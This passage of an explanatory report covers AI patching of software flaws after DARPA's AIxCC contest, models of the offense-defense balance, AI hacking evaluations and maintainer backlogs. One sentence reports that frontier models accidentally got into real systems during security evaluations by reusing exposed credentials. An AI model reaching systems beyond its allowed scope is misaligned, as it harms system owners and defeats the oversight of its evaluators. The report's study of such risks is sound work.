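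Zhang and colleagues also tested how well an off-the-shelf tool could repair flaws. They gave Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, the crashing input and crash report for each of the 63 planted flaws. Running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was available during the contest, it correctly patched 33. They concluded that a system that reliably combined standard techniques like these could have finished in the top three. This is plausible, but they tested each technique in a laboratory, where it did not have to handle dozens of tasks at once. Still, the result suggests that the contest rewarded systems more for handling many different projects than for solving very hard problems.

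### Patches that pass the tests but are wrong

A patch can stop the crash, pass every test and still be wrong. In one of the flaws planted in Wireshark, the code relied on a network packet's stated length in a memory operation. The sender chooses that number, and it need not match the amount of data that arrives. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) reports that many coding agents kept relying on the same number in their patches. Such a patch may block the packet used in the test, but an attacker can send another with a different stated length.

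Other semantically incorrect patches change what the program does. In the image library libavif, one patch stopped the crash but produced the wrong colors at the edges of pictures. The automatic tests did not check those colors, so only a human reviewer caught the mistake.

The contest had some protection against such errors. The organizers tested each patch on crashing inputs from every team and, according to *PatchIsland* (2026), a paper on Team Atlanta's patching system, later checked submitted patches by hand. The count of 43 patched flaws is therefore more trustworthy than one based on automatic tests alone.

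| Test | System | Correct repairs | Wrong patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIxCC final, 2025 | Team Atlanta | 31 patches | 16% |
| AIxCC final, 2025 | Trail of Bits | 19 patches | 21% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 33 of 63 flaws | 38% |
| Zhang and colleagues | MultiRetrieval, a simple patching agent | 31 of 63 flaws | 46% |
| Team Atlanta, February 2026 | Weakest of ten combinations | about 36 of 63 flaws | about 40% |
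| Team Atlanta, February 2026 | Best of ten combinations | about 45 of 63 flaws | about 20% |

Zhang and colleagues compare the finalists' 16% to 21% directly with the general agents' 38% to 46%, but the two ranges measure different things. The finalists' rates include patches that failed for any reason, such as not stopping the crash, while the general agents' rates include only patches that passed every automatic check before a reviewer rejected them. The finalists also chose which patches to submit.

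Some of the other finalists were less accurate than the top two. About 68% of Theori's patches and 77% of those from the team All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain were wrong, mostly because of bursts of bad submissions on one or two tasks. Shellphish submitted 11 patches, all of them correct. It fuzzed each patched program for five minutes before submitting, which probably helped, though it may also have had easier flaws to fix.

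### Newer models and harder flaws

For its February 2026 retest, Team Atlanta tested ten combinations of four coding agents and five newer models, and reviewed all 630 resulting patches by hand. The best combinations correctly repaired about 45 of the same 63 flaws in a single run, up from 33 for Claude Code in the earlier study, whose result combined three runs. The choice of model mattered more than the agent software, and moving from Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 clearly improved results.

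Even with the best combinations, about a fifth of the patches were wrong in ways the automatic checks had missed. The most common problem was that the patch changed the program's normal behavior. The second most common was that it stopped the crash without fixing the cause. Team Atlanta reduced the errors by collecting patches from three agents and asking a model to choose the best, without telling it which were correct.

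Xu and colleagues, whose group at Texas A&M includes members of the Fuzzing Brain team, reported that Claude Code repaired 16 of 19 Java flaws from AIxCC, while the best of their purpose-built systems repaired 13. But they counted a patch as correct if it stopped the crash and passed the project's tests, so some of the 16 may be incorrect in ways those checks missed.

The password-manager company 1Password got a much worse result in 2026. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six recently disclosed flaws in software including Chrome and the Linux kernel, and both models had a low success rate. The researchers concluded that highly automated repair was more likely to change a program's behavior, add new flaws or hide old ones than to fix the intended flaw.

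The 1Password researchers deliberately chose serious flaws that were harder to fix. The official fixes had required substantial changes in several places, whereas many AIxCC flaws needed only a standard repair, such as a length check. A patch also had to block every known attack route without changing the software's behavior in unwanted ways. In some trials, the researchers gave the models incomplete or incorrect information, as a hurried developer might. Six flaws are too few to establish a general failure rate, but the study is a good reason not to apply AIxCC's 68% to the most serious flaws.

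A larger test from September 2026 falls between these results. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PatchBench*, assembled 213 flaws from 32 C and C++ projects. They chose flaws whose cause lay outside the functions named in the crash report, so that an agent could not simply add a check where the program had crashed. They also altered the surrounding code to stop models from reproducing a published fix from memory. Memorization was a concern because about a quarter of the agents' patches for an older set of public flaws had closely matched the developers' own.

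The best agent, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.6 Sol, stopped the original crash in 97.2% of cases but correctly repaired 59.2% of the flaws. Across all 11 systems tested, counting every patch that stopped the original crash as a success would have overstated success by a factor of 1.83.

Shen and colleagues also ran the top three AIxCC systems with newer models. Team Atlanta's system repaired 48.4% of the flaws, Trail of Bits' 42.7% and Theori's 29.6%, all below Codex. Team Atlanta's system fell short partly because the team had built it around the weaknesses of earlier models. One of its patching agents could change only a single function at a time, which kept an older model on track but prevented a newer one from making a repair that involved several. Trail of Bits' system often produced no patch because it failed to find the relevant code, and Theori's sometimes ended a run early, for example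 when a patch could not be applied. When the researchers raised the spending limit from $5 to $25 per flaw, Codex's success rate rose only slightly, to 61.5%.

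## Whether automated bug-finding favors attackers or defenders

Attackers only need a machine that finds flaws, while maintainers need one that also repairs them. Researchers use the term "offense-defense balance" for whether a technology helps attackers or defenders more, but they measure it in different ways, such as by the incentive to attack, the spending each side needs, or the damage done. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) concludes that an overall verdict is probably not very useful, since the goal is to push the balance toward defense either way. A narrower and more workable question is how many machine-detectable flaws attackers can use before defenders fix them.

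### The case for defenders

DARPA officials made the case for defenders when they announced the AIxCC results. Kathleen Fisher told reporters that the contest had "fundamentally changed our understanding of what is possible" in finding flaws and, more importantly, in fixing them, according to Nextgov's *DARPA unveils winners of AI challenge to boost critical infrastructure cybersecurity*. Andrew Carney called good patching the crucial accomplishment. He also saw evidence that a system may be better able to repair a flaw it found itself. The AIxCC systems took an average of 45 minutes to submit a patch.

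Defenders can also search for flaws first. A developer can scan each change before releasing it, much as the systems did in AIxCC's delta scans. A flaw removed at that stage never reaches users, so they don't have to install a fix.

Access to source code is a weaker advantage. It helps companies that keep their code private, but anyone can read the open-source software that AIxCC used. It may also matter less than it did. *AI's 'middle class' has gotten dramatically better at hacking* (Johnson, 2026) describes tests by the security company XBOW in which GPT-5.5 without the source code of web applications beat GPT-5 with it. Being able to interact with the running application mattered more than having the source code.

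Finally, DARPA argued that defenders could have the tools immediately. It released four of the seven finalists' systems on the day of the announcement and promised the rest within weeks. DARPA's director, Stephen Winchell, said the technology would give defenders "a much-needed edge". But attackers can download the same systems, so the edge depends on defenders using them more than attackers do.

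### The case for attackers

Attackers and defenders can both use an input that crashes a program. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that AI developed for defense may also speed up offense, and treats the net effect as an open question.

Attackers can also choose where to strike. A defender who fixes 99 flaws out of 100 may still lose to someone who finds the last one. This advantage matters less in a well-designed network, where an intruder has to get past several defenses before anyone notices. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) models this situation and finds that the chance of a breach depends heavily on the relative speed of the two sides. In the model, a small gain in the defenders' relative speed can offset an exponential increase in the number of attacks, and a small loss of speed can do as much harm. Defenders can slow an intruder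 by locking accounts or requiring human approval for risky actions.

A patch protects only the people who install it, and anyone else can read it to find out where the flaw was. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarizes Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working attack. Maintainers therefore gain less from keeping a flaw quiet while they prepare the fix.

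Dave Chismon, a senior technologist at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argued in September 2026 that AI currently helps attackers more than defenders (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). He reasoned that an attack either works or it doesn't, which gives an automated system a clear signal to learn from. Defense often has no such signal, and a defender's mistake can shut down the company's own systems, so someone has to weigh each action and take responsibility for it.

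Chismon was writing mainly about defending live networks. His argument applies less strongly to code repair, where a machine can test its own patches. It still applies because automatic tests miss many wrong patches.

### How the balance changes with more searching

*How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019), by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, offers a way to reconcile the two cases. When both sides invest more, the effect varies by technology. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) notes that Garfinkel and Dafoe thought missiles likely favored the attacker. For software vulnerabilities, their model suggested that more investment helps attackers at first and defenders later.

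In a simplified model, a program has 100 flaws, and attackers and defenders each independently find any given flaw with probability *p*. Defenders fix every flaw they find, so attackers can use a flaw only if they find it and the defenders miss it. The probability of this is *p*(1 − *p*).

| Share of flaws each side finds | Flaws only the attacker knows, on average | Chance that there is at least one |
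|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | over 99.9% |
| 50% | 25 | nearly 100% |
| 90% | 9 | over 99.9% |
| 99% | 1 | 63% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | about 10% |

When both sides find few of the flaws, extra searching mostly gives attackers flaws that defenders have missed. Once both sides find more than half, defenders remove flaws faster than attackers find new ones. But an attacker who needs only one flaw remains in a strong position until defenders have found nearly all of them.

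Garfinkel and Dafoe's result depends on both sides searching equally hard. If the attacker finds 50% of the flaws and the defender only 10%, the attacker has 45 out of every 100 flaws to choose from. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), which is about organizations that are slow to adopt new defenses, says the result matters in practice only if companies invest. The simplified version also assumes that developers add no new flaws and that every fix works and reaches users at once.

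Its other assumption, that the two sides search independently, is probably too pessimistic. In May 2026, Linus Torvalds, the founder of Linux, complained that the kernel's private security mailing list had become almost unmanageable because researchers using the same AI tools kept reporting the same flaws (Poireault, 2026, *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*). Duplicates waste maintainers' time, but they also suggest that defenders who search will find much of what attackers using similar tools would find. If the overlap were complete, attackers could exploit only flaws that defenders had found but not yet fixed.

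### A worked example from AIxCC

In AIxCC, the seven systems together patched 43 of the 54 planted flaws they found. If a defender ran all seven systems and applied every correct patch, an attacker running the same systems on the same code would still know of 11 unpatched flaws. Neither side would know about the nine planted flaws that every system missed.

Few defenders would run all seven systems. A defender who ran only Team Atlanta's, which produced 31 accepted patches, would leave at least 23 of the 54 vulnerabilities open to an attacker who ran all seven.

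The number is much higher if users are slow to install the patches. In November 2026, attackers began exploiting a flaw in OpenSSH, a widely used remote-login program, within nine hours of its disclosure (Markovic, 2026, *OpenSSH flaw exploited in the wild just hours after disclosure (CVE-2026-123158)*). Suppose attackers were that fast with all 43 patched flaws, and a company installed updates once a week. If each patch came out when its flaw was disclosed, at a random time in the week, the company would install it within nine hours only about 5% of the time (9 of 168 hours).

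| Defender | Patched flaws still open after nine hours | Never patched | Total open, of 54 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installs immediately | 0 | 11 | 11 |
| Installs once a day | about 27 | 11 | about 38 |
| Installs once a week | about 41 | 11 | about 52 |

The nine-hour figure comes from one unusually fast case, attackers never use most flaws, and the update schedules are invented for the example. Even so, how soon a company installs patches matters far more here than the quality of the repair tools. If the systems had patched all 54 flaws, the company with weekly updates would still have had about 51 open after nine hours.

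The example also assumes that the attacker can turn every crash into a working attack, which is often impossible, and it applies only to software already in use. If a developer finds the same 54 flaws before release, the developer can fix 43 of them without users having to install an update. Automated bug-finding therefore favors defenders more clearly in new code than in the large amount of old code already in use.

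### AI as an attacker in 2026

AIxCC did not include working attacks or live targets, and it did not test whether maintainers would accept the patches and users would install them. Most of the evidence on attacks has come since April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic considered the model too dangerous for general release and gave it to selected organizations through Project Glasswing so that they could find and fix flaws in important software first.

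Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) checked Anthropic's claims against the public evidence. Its index combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model can build an attack on a known flaw. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. Only one benchmark was explicitly about defense, so the index provides little evidence about whether defensive skills improved as much.

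The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Across 21 notable organizations, the number of serious flaws recorded in May 2026 was 262% above the 2025 baseline. But Glasswing included up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and Epoch AI could not tell how much of the rise came from a better model and how much from more searching. Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in curl and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI took this as a sign that earlier AI tools had already found what Mythos Preview could find. The result also fits Garfinkel and Dafoe's later stage, when defenders have searched so thoroughly that little is left for others to find. But curl is one of the most heavily audited programs in the world, and most software is far from that stage.

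By contrast, XBOW's tests showed that Mythos Preview was excellent at finding vulnerabilities but less effective at exploiting them, according to Johnson. The two assessments may disagree because they used different targets. XBOW specializes in web applications, while several of Epoch AI's benchmarks used a browser's JavaScript engine or the Linux kernel.

Attacking a whole network is harder than attacking one program. The UK AI Security Institute tests this in "cyber ranges", which are simulated networks. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range that represented a small, weakly defended company. By December two OpenAI models had beaten Zero Energy, the institute's hardest range, which had stronger security and no deliberately planted way in, as UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew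 through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the details:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The institute had spent five months building the range and expected it to last much longer. It ran the tests with the models' safeguards against hacking switched off, so the results don't show what an ordinary customer can get the models to do. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start and that no security team was watching the network. The lack of a security team matters more, because defenders who notice an intruder can respond. After testing Mythos Preview, AISI had said it planned to build ranges with active monitoring and real-time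 response.

In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta also accidentally got into real systems during security evaluations, usually by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials.

Attackers do not necessarily need the best model. XBOW found that GPT-5.5, which was no longer at the frontier by August 2026, missed 10% of vulnerabilities, compared with 40% for GPT-5. Cheaper models, including the open-weight GLM-5.2, had become good enough at many hacking tasks that running them repeatedly could sometimes beat a more expensive model. Six months earlier, such models had tended to get lost in long tasks. More computing still helps. In an Anthropic experiment on 15 open-source projects, agents that shared information found 266 vulnerabilities, while agents working separately found 21, though the coordinated group processed about four times as much text. Large companies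 can afford such searches more easily than most criminals can, which helps defenders.

In September 2026 software makers were issuing patches at record rates, but nobody had seen a comparable increase in attacks. By late November the NCSC was reporting "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The agency said that none of the weaknesses involved were new. It blamed the rise largely on freely available hacking software combined with either cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. So far, then, the main problem has been old weaknesses that organizations had not fixed, and finding more zero-days would do little to solve it.

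### Whether defenders can absorb the findings

DARPA's open release did not lead to wide use. In *OSS-CRS*, Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the code and found that all seven systems were still largely unusable outside their original teams more than six months after the release. The teams had built their systems for the contest's cloud environment, which had since shut down. Team Atlanta's system needed more than 20 virtual machines and could not scan a new project without that environment. A few teams had released versions or instructions for running their systems locally, but nobody could easily combine one team's fuzzer with another's patcher.

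Chin and colleagues built a common platform that runs on ordinary machines and limits what each system can spend. Most of them work at Georgia Tech, one of the institutions behind Team Atlanta. They moved Team Atlanta's system to the platform and found 10 previously unknown bugs, 3 of them high-severity, in 8 open-source projects. This is good evidence that the technology works outside the contest, but it does not show how many bugs the system missed.

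DARPA had promised to inform maintainers of the zero-days found in the contest itself. It announced 18, one of which maintainers had discovered and patched in parallel. The announcement included the number of patches that teams had supplied, but not the number that maintainers had accepted.

Maintainers already had more reports than they could handle. In January 2026 curl ended its bug bounty after a flood of poor AI-generated reports. Poireault writes that many of the reports were genuine by that spring, but this did not reduce the work. The team behind OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, went from receiving about nine reports and enquiries a month to roughly 70. Banks told the security company Chainguard that they had used AI to find vulnerabilities they were not equipped to fix. The maintainers of the video software FFmpeg criticized Google for sending valid bug reports without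 patches.

Several groups of companies have formed to deal with the backlog. *New coalition aims to streamline open source bug fixes* (SC Media, 2026) reports that one of them, Athena, led by Chainguard, had processed over 20,000 findings and developed more than 2,000 patches by late June 2026. That is about one patch for every ten findings, although some findings are duplicates and one patch can fix several.

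The Linux Foundation's Akrites, launched the same month, has more than 20 founding members, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Each must contribute one to ten engineers. *Linux Foundation's Akrites to Go Live in September* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Akrites received thousands of vulnerability reports in its first two months and that about 30% were duplicates. Akrites is building a language-model system to remove duplicates and draft patches. If OpenSSL's 70 monthly messages contained the same share of duplicates, removing them would leave 49, still more than five times the old number. Akrites therefore also needs engineers to review and finish the repairs. It has promised to act as "maintainer of last resort" for important packages that nobody maintains.

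### Whether early access can preserve a lead

Supporters of Glasswing and OpenAI's similar program, Daybreak, reply that defenders who get the best models first can remove many flaws before attackers have equally good tools. In the simplified model above, attackers who find half the flaws are left with 25 to use if defenders also find half, but only five if defenders find 90%. Automated triage would help defenders use their head start by merging duplicate reports and discarding false alarms. Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's main advantages in finding flaws may be fewer false alarms and better judgments of severity, both of which save reviewers' time.

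This only works if attackers don't already have comparable tools. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* calls this the main point in dispute and notes that the security expert Bruce Schneier called the announcement a marketing stunt. The security startup AISLE found that even some small open models could recognize several of the flaws Anthropic had publicized, which weakens the case for restricting access. But recognizing a flaw is easier than finding it in millions of lines of code, and Epoch AI's results suggest that Mythos Preview had a real lead in building attacks. Epoch's seven-month estimate is a rough guide to how long such a lead might last.

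Seven months is enough to repair a lot of software, but it may not be enough to get the repairs installed. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months*, reports that the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, pointed out in early November that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in the previous month. In *We All Depend on Open Source. We Will Defend It Together*, Akrites accepts that attackers can use AI to work backward from a published patch to the flaw, and says it will judge its success by how many patches people deploy. Early access gives the most protection to organizations that update quickly. For those that update slowly, a burst of new patches may temporarily increase the danger, because each one gives attackers another flaw to study.
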